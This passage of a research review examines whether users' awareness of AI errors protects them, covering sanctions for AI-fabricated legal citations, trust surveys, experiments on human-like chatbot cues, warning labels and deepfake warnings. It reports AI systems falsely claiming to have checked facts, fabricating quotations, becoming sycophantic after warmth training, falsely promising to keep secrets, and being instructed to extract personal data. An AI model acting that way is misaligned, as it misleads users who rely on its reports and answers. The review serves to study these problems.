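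The case became famous. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) says he had expected the story to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against similar mistakes, an assumption he now calls naive. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the number of decisions in Charlotin's database at 712 in December 2025. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported 1,600, from 35 countries, by June 2026. Vaquill, a legal-data company, found 2,184 on the database's page in October.

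By Vaquill's count, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involve people representing themselves, and 587 involve lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. During those years, as the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn notes, courts issued orders on the use of AI, professional bodies published ethics opinions, and lawyers could take courses on the subject.

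These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. That number has presumably grown quickly, and judges and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting fabrications. The database covers only decisions in which a court discussed the problem, including some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most importantly, it omits lawyers who check every citation because they know the risk, so it can't show how often knowing the risk protects them.

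Knowing that AI errs sometimes fails to protect people from its errors. Some lawyers who filed AI fabrications admitted that they had known the risk, and others plainly had. internetcases' *Immigration attorney hit with sanctions for using Claude* describes *Kaur v. Desso*, a 2025 case in which a lawyer trying to stop a client's deportation filed a brief containing quotations that Claude Sonnet 4 had fabricated. He was ill and working to an expedited schedule. He admitted that he hadn't verified the quotations even though he knew that AI tools were prone to hallucinate. The court concluded that he had either consciously avoided checking or deliberately ignored the other side's warning, and fined him $1,000.

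The lawyer in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026) was unusually well informed about AI. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and led internal training on AI, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026). More than 200 of the firm's employees had completed its course on AI ethics. He used an AI search tool to help draft and condense a brief for Delaware's Court of Chancery. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the citations himself. The other side pointed out fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. His correction removed quotation marks but kept inaccurate descriptions of the cases. In November 2026 the judge ordered him to pay $2,500, but didn't order further training, which she considered redundant.

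Getting into trouble over an AI error may not stop a lawyer from submitting more of them. Public Personnel Law's *Attorney sanctioned after including AI generated hallucinations* (2025) quotes a New York judge's account of a lawyer who faced a request for sanctions over an AI-invented citation. The brief he filed in his defence contained several new AI-invented citations. He blamed colleagues whom he hadn't supervised properly.

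These cases are weaker evidence for a persistent impression than they first appear. The lawyer in *Kaur* was short of time, and the lawyer in *Leiske* may have trusted his colleagues' check rather than the AI. Some lawyers may knowingly take the risk because they think they are unlikely to be caught. They might find that risk tolerable, since the median sum is $3,000 in the American entries that involve a lawyer and a sum of money. All of this could happen with a tool that had no human-like qualities.

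The invented citations do resemble the accountant's problem in one way. A lawyer normally cites a decision after finding and reading it, so a citation implies that somebody has done that work, much as "I've checked this for you" does. A model can produce the citation without doing the work. Lawyers can easily check, though, because a citation identifies the document to look for. The accountant's assistant names no source, so she would have to work out where to look.

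### Trust after a hallucination

Catching an AI in an error oneself might have more effect than learning about other users' mistakes from training courses or court orders. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, conducted around the start of 2025. Among the 187 who used language models, 82% had heard of hallucinations and 68% said they had experienced them. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss.

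Unchanged trust can be sensible rather than complacent, because someone who already expected errors learns little from finding one. Some participants said they had been sceptical from the beginning, and 11% described adjusting their trust to the situation. One trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be right. Learning about hallucinations did affect some participants, at least for the moment. They hadn't known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example, and they reported a significant loss of trust. One said she now felt insecure about every answer AI had ever given her.

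Ryser and colleagues conclude that users adjust their trust to the context instead of becoming distrustful in general. The survey supports this as a description of how people see themselves, but it can't show whether they check more when it matters. A participant who says she trusts an answer 70% still has to decide whether to open another source, and may not if she is busy. The researchers also recruited partly through their own university and LinkedIn, so the participants may have been unusually interested in the topic. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and more than half reported mistakes at work because they relied on it too much.

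### Overreliance without a human manner

None of these studies varied how human-like the system seemed. The three trials by Qazi's team each varied the advice, the information people had about it, or whether they had access to the AI. The lawyers used whatever tools they had, and the survey asked about ChatGPT in general. So the research shows that informed people sometimes act on wrong answers, but it doesn't show that a confident or friendly manner made them more likely to do so. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

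In the mammogram experiment, radiologists saw only suggested categories, without conversation or human-like touches such as "I think" or expressions of sympathy. Even the very experienced ones did far worse when the suggestions were wrong. Ten correct suggestions beforehand may have been enough to persuade them to trust the system. This gives some support to the defenders' reply that the accountant's real problem was the hallucinated date.

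## Whether a human-like manner changes what informed users do

To isolate the effect of a human-like manner, researchers have to give people more and less human-like versions of the same system and tell everyone that it is an AI. Few experiments do both. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two unusually large studies with 3,500 participants in ten countries.

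### One chatbot in four versions

The first study was a survey of what makes a chatbot seem human. The researchers told 1,100 people that they were dealing with a chatbot, then had them talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes, in their own language, about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers had instructed the model not to pretend to be human. Even so, 68% of participants rated it as human-like and 75% as conscious.

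The questionnaire may have prompted some of those ratings. When participants described in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% the chatbot's grasp of their point of view and 22.5% its speed, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. These percentages are rough because a language model sorted the answers, and the two researchers who sorted a sample by hand often disagreed.

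People who had used AI a lot and people who had used it little found the chatbot about equally human-like. This counts somewhat against Heyselaar's idea that social responses fade as a technology becomes familiar, but a proper test would have to follow the same people over time.

The researchers used these answers to design an experiment with another 2,400 people, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They varied two things:

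- *Design.* The human-like chatbot had a name such as Alex and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The machine-like one had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral tone.
- *Sociability.* The sociable chatbot was warm, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other kept to facts and the task.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the version with both sets of human-like cues 0.39 points more human-like than the version with neither. Human-like design alone added 0.20 points and sociability alone added 0.18, so the combined effect was about the sum of the two. The cues did not significantly change how intelligent, competent or conscious the chatbot seemed.

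### Trusting it with money

After the conversation, each participant received 100 points, convertible into real money, and decided how many to entrust to the AI. The researchers tripled whatever she sent, and the AI chose how much to give back. If she sent *x* points and received *y*, she ended up with

(100 − *x*) + *y*.

Participants therefore gained from sending points only if the AI returned more than a third of what it received. They knew that the AI was trying to maximise its own points.

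Participants entrusted almost the same amount to the most and least human-like versions of the chatbot. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly −0.11 to 0.12, with about 600 people per version). But they wrote more to the most human-like version, by 0.25 standard deviations. If the amounts written are roughly normally distributed, a person using that version would write more than a person using the least human-like one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the manner made no difference. The chatbot also wrote more in the human-like versions, which may have encouraged people to do the same.

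This is good evidence that a human-like manner doesn't necessarily make informed people more trusting. It is weaker evidence about the accountant, because expecting an AI to share money is different from believing its answer. Participants also reported how much they trusted the chatbot, including whether its information was correct, and the human-like versions didn't significantly increase this kind of trust either. But they had been making small talk, where an error has no consequences. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ for medical or financial advice, for voice, or over months of use. Even the least human-like version was still GPT-4o, which is fluent and sociable by default, so the experiment didn't test a chatbot without human-like traits.

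(Three of the four researchers work for Google, which sells conversational AI. They state that the company had no role in the design or analysis.)

The average could also hide opposite effects in different countries. In Brazil, human-like cues made people more willing to use the chatbot again and to see it as a friend, and they reported trusting it more. In Japan, the version with human-like design but little sociability lowered all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese participants, who may be more used to human-like machines, found the cues inauthentic.

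The country results are much less certain than the overall ones. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of 0.4 standard deviations or more. The researchers compared three versions with the least human-like one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. If a human-like manner had no effect anywhere, about five of these would still be statistically significant by chance. The researchers call the country analyses exploratory, yet they conclude from them that rules for human-like AI should differ between cultures. That conclusion needs stronger evidence.

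### Trusting what it says

These results are compatible with Stefanie Klein's 2025 meta-analysis, which found that human-like cues slightly increase rapport and trust. An increase in trust of a tenth of a standard deviation, for example, would fall within the money task's margin of error.

In *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, Huo, Li and Lin (2026) tested trust in health advice, where errors matter more. They showed 536 people in China a video about sleep problems, presented by an avatar and labelled as AI-generated. Everyone got the same advice and medical disclaimer, but in one version the avatar looked more lifelike, gestured and spoke more personally. The two versions also differed in length.

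The more human-like avatar gave viewers a stronger sense that somebody was present, but it had no significant direct effect on how much they trusted the information. Viewers who felt that presence more strongly tended to find the avatar more credible, and those who found it more credible tended to trust the information more. Huo and colleagues found that this indirect effect was statistically significant. However, they measured all three attitudes in one questionnaire straight after the video, so they can't establish which came first. Viewers who liked the video may also have rated everything highly.

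The study also measured whether viewers intended to use the advice, but it counted looking for further evidence and consulting a professional as using it. A high score could therefore mean that a viewer planned to follow the avatar's advice or planned to check it. For the accountant, following wrong advice could lead to a penalty, while checking it would take only a few minutes.

### Telling it more

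*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, concludes that people's behaviour towards artificial agents can resemble their behaviour towards humans, although they credit agents with fewer social qualities and show less moral concern for them. A user might therefore confide in a chatbot while knowing that it is a machine.

Several experiments suggest that human-like cues encourage people to disclose information. *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (2023) found that people revealed more to the chatbot that looked most human, even though its picture never moved. The paper had predicted that they would reveal most to a chatbot that didn't look very human. *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues* varied a chatbot's appearance and wording separately, and reports positive effects of human-like wording in an experiment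 on people's tendency to disclose information.

A smaller experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues seems to show that what people know makes little difference to how they respond to a chatbot presented as human. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes how 22 adults each talked to two identical chatbots about topics such as their health, work and social life. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant. Participants wrote longer answers to Sam, found Sam more comforting and rated Sam as more capable of feeling and acting, yet most suspected that both were chatbots. Laban concludes that participants did not have to believe the introduction for it to change their behaviour.

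But suspecting that Sam is a chatbot isn't the same as knowing it. Someone who is 80% sure still thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a researcher will read her answers, so she has a sensible reason to write fuller ones. The researchers had also told participants something false about who was answering, which doesn't happen to an informed user. So the study mainly shows that a claim to be human can affect people even when they doubt it.

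Participants also rated D12 as slightly friendlier and used more emotional language with it, but they didn't find either chatbot significantly more trustworthy than the other.

A much larger study found that labelling strongly affects how close people feel to an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) ran two randomised studies in which 492 people had online text conversations designed to build closeness. In emotionally engaging conversations, AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. The AI's way of writing was evidently good at creating closeness, but the results support the view that knowing one is talking to a machine offers some protection, though people may still feel fairly close to it.

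A company that wants users' data can make its chatbot friendly, but it can also instruct the chatbot to extract personal information. King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* describes tests in which researchers gave ready-made models such instructions, using three different strategies. These chatbots obtained up to 12.5 times as much personal information. That figure measures the effect of deliberate extraction rather than of an ordinary friendly manner.

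Some human-like phrases also make false claims about privacy. 404 Media's *New study reveals the manipulative dark patterns of AI chatbots* reports that when researchers asked Meta's chatbot to promise not to tell anyone a secret, it replied "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul." But Meta receives what users type. Like "I've checked this for you", the promise could mislead even an informed user, because software could in principle keep messages private.

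### When politeness helps

A pleasant manner doesn't always make people less careful. In an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues include in their review, Pak and colleagues gave people a difficult quiz and a chatbot to help with it, which mixed hallucinated answers with correct ones. They measured how well people distinguished the two and how readily they accepted answers in general, and found that a polite assistant made people less susceptible to hallucinations.

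This is closer to the accountant's situation than the money task is, because participants had to decide which answers to accept. The result contradicts the prediction that pleasant wording makes people less careful. Politeness may have made the answers sound more like suggestions than rulings, and so easier to reject. But politeness is only one human-like cue, and it differs from sympathy and even more from a claim to have looked something up.

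People also expect to judge answers in a quiz. The accountant has other work to do and may not consider whether each reply is right.

### Warmth that changes the answers

In all of these experiments, the researchers tried to change how people respond to a system. But training a model to be warm may also change the content of its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on GPT-4o and four smaller models with public weights.

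They took 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style, with more empathy and validation, while keeping its meaning and facts. They then trained the five models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm models gave more wrong answers in all four areas. The average increase was 7.4 percentage points, or about one extra wrong answer for every 13 or 14 questions. This was a large change, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, which is above the average for plain questions. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026), most models will confirm that the claim that coughing prevents a heart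 attack is a hoax, but a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response".

The gap depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

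Warm models thus performed worst when a user was upset or already wrong. Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is a form of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to echo its user's views even when they are incorrect. People do something similar when they soften the truth to spare a struggling friend. Ibrahim and colleagues haven't established the cause, but they suggest that models may learn the pattern from human conversations or from raters who reward warmth over correctness.

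The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Training can make a model worse overall, but the warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, whose knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 points to 7.0. Most importantly, when the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the resulting models were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more so. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also tended to cause errors, though fewer and less consistently.

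This weakens the reply that the accountant's problem was the hallucinated date rather than the friendly tone. If training for warmth makes wrong dates more likely, the tone and the error may have a common cause. Even if she regarded every kind word as a stock phrase, she could still get more wrong answers than a plainer model would have given her. She could also know that AI makes mistakes without knowing that the company had accepted some loss of accuracy for a warmer tone.

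It is uncertain how far this applies to today's leading assistants, because Ibrahim and colleagues used models from 2024 and a simple training method. The largest companies may use methods that reward warmth and accuracy together, and messages that combine sadness, a factual question and a mistaken belief may be rare. But small developers of companion and counselling apps are likely to use methods like the one in the study, and their users are more likely to be upset. The researchers say that some ways of making a model warm may not have this effect, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

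### Making the output less human-like

If human-like wording causes problems, the obvious remedy is to remove it. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 ways to do so. Some came from earlier research and the rest from an exercise in which 350 Americans rewrote chatbot replies to make them less human-like. They removed "I" and "I think", apologies, compliments, questions about the user's feelings and claims to remember a past, and added statements that the system was an AI or couldn't do something.

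Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether the edits changed how readers saw or used the replies, so the inventory doesn't show which of the 28 work. They found 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's wording, but only five had tested whether the changes reduced anthropomorphism. About 80% of the replies contained something that at least one person in the exercise found human-like, so a developer would have to rewrite most of a chatbot's replies to remove every such cue.

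Some edits clearly failed to make the system sound less human. One participant changed "I was a young teenager" to "I was a young AI", which still gives the system a childhood. Other edits removed information that users need when deciding whether to trust an answer. Many participants thought uncertainty sounded human, because a machine shouldn't feel doubt, so they deleted words like "maybe" and "probably". Some also removed statements about what the system couldn't do, such as "I am not designed to diagnose". In other replies, participants added uncertainty so that the system would seem to have no opinions of its own.

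The edits also work badly on the accountant's reply. Removing the first person from "I've checked this for you" gives something like "Date verified", which sounds more like a machine but is just as false. It may even be more convincing if people expect machines not to make mistakes. Participants also made some replies less human-like by adding phrases like "based on an Internet search". They had seen only the user's message and the chatbot's reply, so they couldn't know whether the system had searched for anything, and the added phrases could themselves mislead users.

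Developers have written their own rules about how a model may present itself. Cheng and colleagues quote rules from a 2022 paper by Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind that forbid a model to pretend to have a body or a life history, claim to have feelings or opinions, or build a relationship with the user. Developers of commercial assistants have since taken a different approach. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, OpenAI called for "empathetic" and "engaging" models in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. (OpenAI has since revised the document.) Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it wanted Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users. These aims are compatible with a ban on claiming to be human, but not with DeepMind's rule against building relationships.

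Warmth has already caused OpenAI trouble in practice. In 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because the model had become too sycophantic.

### Which cues mislead and which inform

Xiao and colleagues sort human-like cues into four kinds: perceptual (such as a face), linguistic (such as the word "I"), behavioural (such as taking the initiative) and cognitive (signs of reasoning or reflection). The experiments on trust and disclosure mostly varied the first two. None tested the phrase "I've checked this for you", which suggests that the system has acted and thought about the result.

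The closest evidence concerns explanations, which also suggest careful thought. Blanchard and colleagues review research in which adding an explanation could make people rely more on an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People also rated explained answers more highly and asked fewer follow-up questions. Citing sources was associated with less reliance on wrong answers, presumably because a source is easier to check than an argument. In another study in the review, matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence brought people's confidence closer to the model's accuracy.

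Whether a cue misleads users depends less on how human it sounds than on whether it varies with the quality of the answer. A name or a friendly emoji is the same for right and wrong answers, so users can't use it to tell them apart. On average, it seems to have little or no effect on informed users' trust, and its clearest effect is that they write a little more. "I'm not sure" sounds just as human, but it is useful if the model produces it mainly when its answer is likely to be wrong. If the model produces it at random, or never, users can't judge from the model's confidence whether an answer is right.

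The effects of warmth training are harder to dismiss than those of a name or an emoji. An average of 7.4 extra errors per 100 questions would matter to an accountant who asks hundreds of questions a year, and a user's scepticism doesn't stop the model from making them. A company can measure the increase before releasing a model by asking the warm and plain versions the same questions, including some from users who sound upset or have the wrong answer in mind.

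A company can let users verify a claim to have checked something, whatever the assistant's tone. The software can display a notice only when a search has taken place, with a link to the page the model used. The accountant could then open the tax authority's page and read the date herself, and the assistant could still wish her well for the busy season.

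## Whether warnings about errors change what people do

A notice that appears only after a real search gives the accountant information about a particular answer. Many chatbots instead carry a fixed warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Companies can add such a warning to any product at almost no cost, but general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed.

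### What a warning has to achieve

A warning about errors prevents a mistake only if the user doubts the answer, checks it, finds the error and acts on what she found. These steps follow from the work of Blanchard and colleagues, who distinguish between scepticism, verification and reliance, and also separate trying to check an answer from checking it successfully.

Let *D* be the probability that a user doubts a wrong answer, *C* the probability that she checks an answer she doubts, *F* the probability that checking reveals the error, and *A* the probability that she then acts on it. The chance that she catches a wrong answer in this way is

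*D* × *C* × *F* × *A*.

Suppose the accountant doubts 40% of wrong dates, checks half of those, finds the error in 80% of her checks and acts on 95% of the errors she finds. She catches about 15% of the wrong dates. If a warning raised her doubt from 40% to 60%, she would catch 23%. If a link to the right page instead led her to check 90% of the dates she doubted, she would catch 27%, with her doubt still at 40%.

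General warnings often fail at the first step, which is getting people to doubt an answer. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people may doubt an answer because something about it looks wrong, or because they know that answers of that kind, such as figures or citations, often are. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" gives them neither reason. Users also have to notice the warning, and Gregory reports in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google gives little prominence to warnings about its AI-generated medical advice. A company can also undermine its own warning by advertising the product as reliable.

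The later steps can fail as well. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which 77 people worked with a language model that supplied planted misinformation. One habit of those who over-relied on it most was accepting false information despite hesitating over it, which suggests they had some doubt but didn't act on it.

### A trial of ChatGPT's own warning

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested ChatGPT's own warning in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. For each case, students chose one diagnosis, read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other, and could then change their answer. A randomly chosen group also saw the warning, prominently displayed.

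Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). Starting from 15.3%, that interval corresponds to rates from roughly 8% to 32%, so the result is consistent with the warning halving the rate or doubling it.

The paper's title is also stronger than its evidence, because the students didn't trust ChatGPT much to begin with. On a scale from 0 (ignoring advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), they averaged 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly lower it further. They also wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The trial therefore doesn't show that people stubbornly over-rely on AI despite warnings.

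The warning may have affected how students thought. Among those who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of the warned students explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the unwarned students. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Accepting less or choosing better

A warning may change people's behaviour without improving it. Suppose a user can't tell which of an assistant's answers are wrong, so she accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. A general warning makes her more cautious about every answer, and she accepts 70% of each. With a targeted cue, such as a mark that appears mainly on doubtful answers, she accepts only 40% of the wrong answers and still accepts 90% of the right ones.

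| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 | 18 |
| General warning | 56 | 14 |
| Targeted cue | 72 | 8 |

With the general warning, she avoids 4 errors but loses 16 right answers, while with the targeted cue she avoids 10 errors and loses no right answers. A real cue would sometimes mark right answers too, but even if she lost 5 of them, it would be far better than the general warning.

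Whether the general warning is worthwhile depends on what mistakes cost. Let *E* be the cost of accepting a wrong answer and *R* the cost of rejecting a right one. The warning helps her only if 4*E* is greater than 16*R*, so an error must be more than four times as costly as a lost answer. More generally, if a share *p* of the answers is wrong and a warning reduces acceptance of all answers equally, it is worthwhile only if

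*E* / *R* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

Claude Fable 5.2 gave one wrong answer in eight on the difficult factual test described earlier. At that rate, a general warning is justified only if accepting a wrong answer does more than seven times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. General warnings therefore become harder to justify as models become more accurate.

Warnings are more useful if the user looks up the answers she doubts instead of discarding them. Suppose each check takes three minutes and always gives her the right answer. With the general warning, she spends an hour on 20 extra checks and catches 4 errors, while with the targeted cue she spends half an hour on 10 checks and catches 10 errors. An accountant might gladly spend the hour if each error could mean a penalty for a client, but the warning helps her only if she does the checking.

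### Three ways to make people more careful

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested whether warnings help people choose when to accept AI advice or only make them accept less of it. In the study, 400 Americans answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, and earned a small bonus for accuracy. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

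One group saw the advice unaltered. For the others, the researchers either added a fixed reminder to verify the advice, highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability, or left the final answer for the participant to work out. The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
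|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that participants followed good and bad advice equally often. Highlighting and implicit answers worked somewhat like the general warning in the invented example. Participants followed less bad advice but also seemed to follow less good advice, although this second drop was not statistically significant.

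The plain reminder was the only one of the three changes that significantly improved the ratio, and it did so only on the logic questions, not when people estimated the contents of a jar. This was the only significant improvement among a dozen such comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. None of the three changes significantly affected how many logic questions people finally got right. But Bo and colleagues also cite classroom research in which a simple disclaimer reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance, so disclaimers do sometimes work.

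The reminder may also work less well in everyday use. Participants saw it only a few times, while a regular user would see it thousands of times. Bo and colleagues expect "alarm fatigue", in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded. Their participants had also chosen an answer before seeing the advice, which probably made them think harder than someone who asks a chatbot first.

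The reminder was written in the first person and included the reason "I may not have complete information about your context". If it did help, a warning can work even in human-like wording. But neither this experiment nor the one by Kıyak and colleagues varied how warm or confident the advice sounded, so they can't show whether a warning makes up for a misleading manner.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to when they needed to check the advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. Those who saw the reminder did somewhat better in one respect, since their confidence rose less after following bad advice than after following good advice.

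### Less trust with the same influence

A longer warning can explain why AI makes mistakes, which might give people a better reason to doubt it. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, using a misleading ChatGPT article that argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone.

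In the first experiment, some of the 603 American adults began by reading a 174-word passage about how AI picks up human biases and can't tell accurate information from inaccurate. Others saw only ChatGPT's usual warning, after the article. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with claims about trickle-down economics and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

The usual warning had no significant effect on people's trust in AI or on the article's influence on their views. The longer passage lowered trust but didn't significantly reduce that influence. Naming ChatGPT rather than a human as the article's author also made no significant difference to its influence, so knowing that a machine had written it apparently gave readers little protection.

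The second experiment had 620 participants and used an article with invented experts and statistics. This time, some participants read a short correction afterwards. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. A longer passage about AI's faults reduced it by 0.25, which was not quite significant, and the two effects didn't differ significantly. When participants read both, the researchers could no longer detect any influence.

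General knowledge of AI's faults may therefore help people once they also have information about the particular claim. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who read only the passage had become more sceptical but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments.

A more charitable explanation for why distrust of AI made so little difference is that an argument about taxes can be persuasive no matter who wrote it. People who agree with its conclusion are partly expressing a political opinion and need not be taking ChatGPT's word for anything. A filing deadline is different because the accountant's only reason to believe the date is that the assistant gave it. Distrusting the assistant should affect her more than it affected these readers, though the experiments didn't test a case like hers.

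### Viewers who knew a video was fake

A warning can also identify a particular item as false. Laws on labelling deepfakes are based on the assumption that such warnings are useful. *Deepfakes* are realistic AI-generated or AI-altered videos of people saying or doing things they never said or did. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether deepfakes still influence people who have read a warning about them.

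In two of the three experiments, participants watched a fictional local official called John Carter admit to taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake that replaced the actor's face with another man's. Before the video, participants read either no warning, a general warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. The specific warning was false for those who saw the real recording. The table shows how many people in the second experiment judged Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason.

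| Warning | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Deepfakes exist | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| This video is a deepfake | 47.1% | 65.8% |

In a comparison group, background noise covered the incriminating words, and only 10.4% judged Carter guilty based on the video, so the specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's effect. In the third experiment, a deepfake showed a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, and 56% of viewers who had read the specific warning still believed she was guilty because of the video.

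Some of these people may not have believed the warning. But across the three experiments, about half of the warned viewers who said they thought the video was fake still relied on it to judge the person guilty. This resembles a persistent impression, though the impression was about a man in a video rather than a machine's knowledge or feelings.

It is unclear how far these viewers were mistaken. The researchers seem to have counted people who answered only "maybe yes" as thinking the video was fake, and someone who is unsure whether a confession is real can reasonably lean towards guilt. Carter also doesn't exist, so viewers may have judged him as they would a character in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in participants' written explanations but say they can't rule it out.

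The general warning had a drawback like the one in the 100-answer example. It lowered viewers' ratings of Carter's guilt after both the real video and the deepfake, without making them significantly more likely to think either video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against using general warnings about deepfakes because they may spread distrust of genuine videos.

A larger follow-up confirms that specific warnings reduce a video's influence but don't remove it. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, each with 1,250 British adults. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then saw a deepfake in which a witness accused a politician of being the driver. Some viewers read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be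 false". They thought the politician less likely to be guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more likely to be guilty than people who saw no video did.

In the second experiment, some viewers also heard that the supposed witness had been convicted of fraud. Together, this information and the warning removed only about half of the effect the video had when the witness seemed respectable and there was no warning. Some remaining suspicion was reasonable, since something "likely to be false" could still be true. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes another study in which fact-checks did not undo all of the damage.

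Spearing and colleagues explain this by saying that people want a complete account of what happened. A warning that discredits the accusation leaves them not knowing who was driving, so they may keep using the accusation to fill the gap. This suggests that warnings would work better if they helped people replace the wrong information. The accountant could do that more easily, because if a warning told her the date was wrong, she could look up the right one and would have no reason to keep using the old one.

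### Sources and visible contradictions

Links to sources make an AI system's answers easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such links on 308 Americans. Each person answered eight hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They had help from Theta, a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. Theta's answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

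| Added to the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(With nothing added, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as a targeted cue should. Explanations made people agree more with right and wrong answers alike, so they didn't help people tell the two apart. This is roughly the opposite of a general warning's effect. When an answer had both sources and an explanation, the sources did little to protect people from errors.

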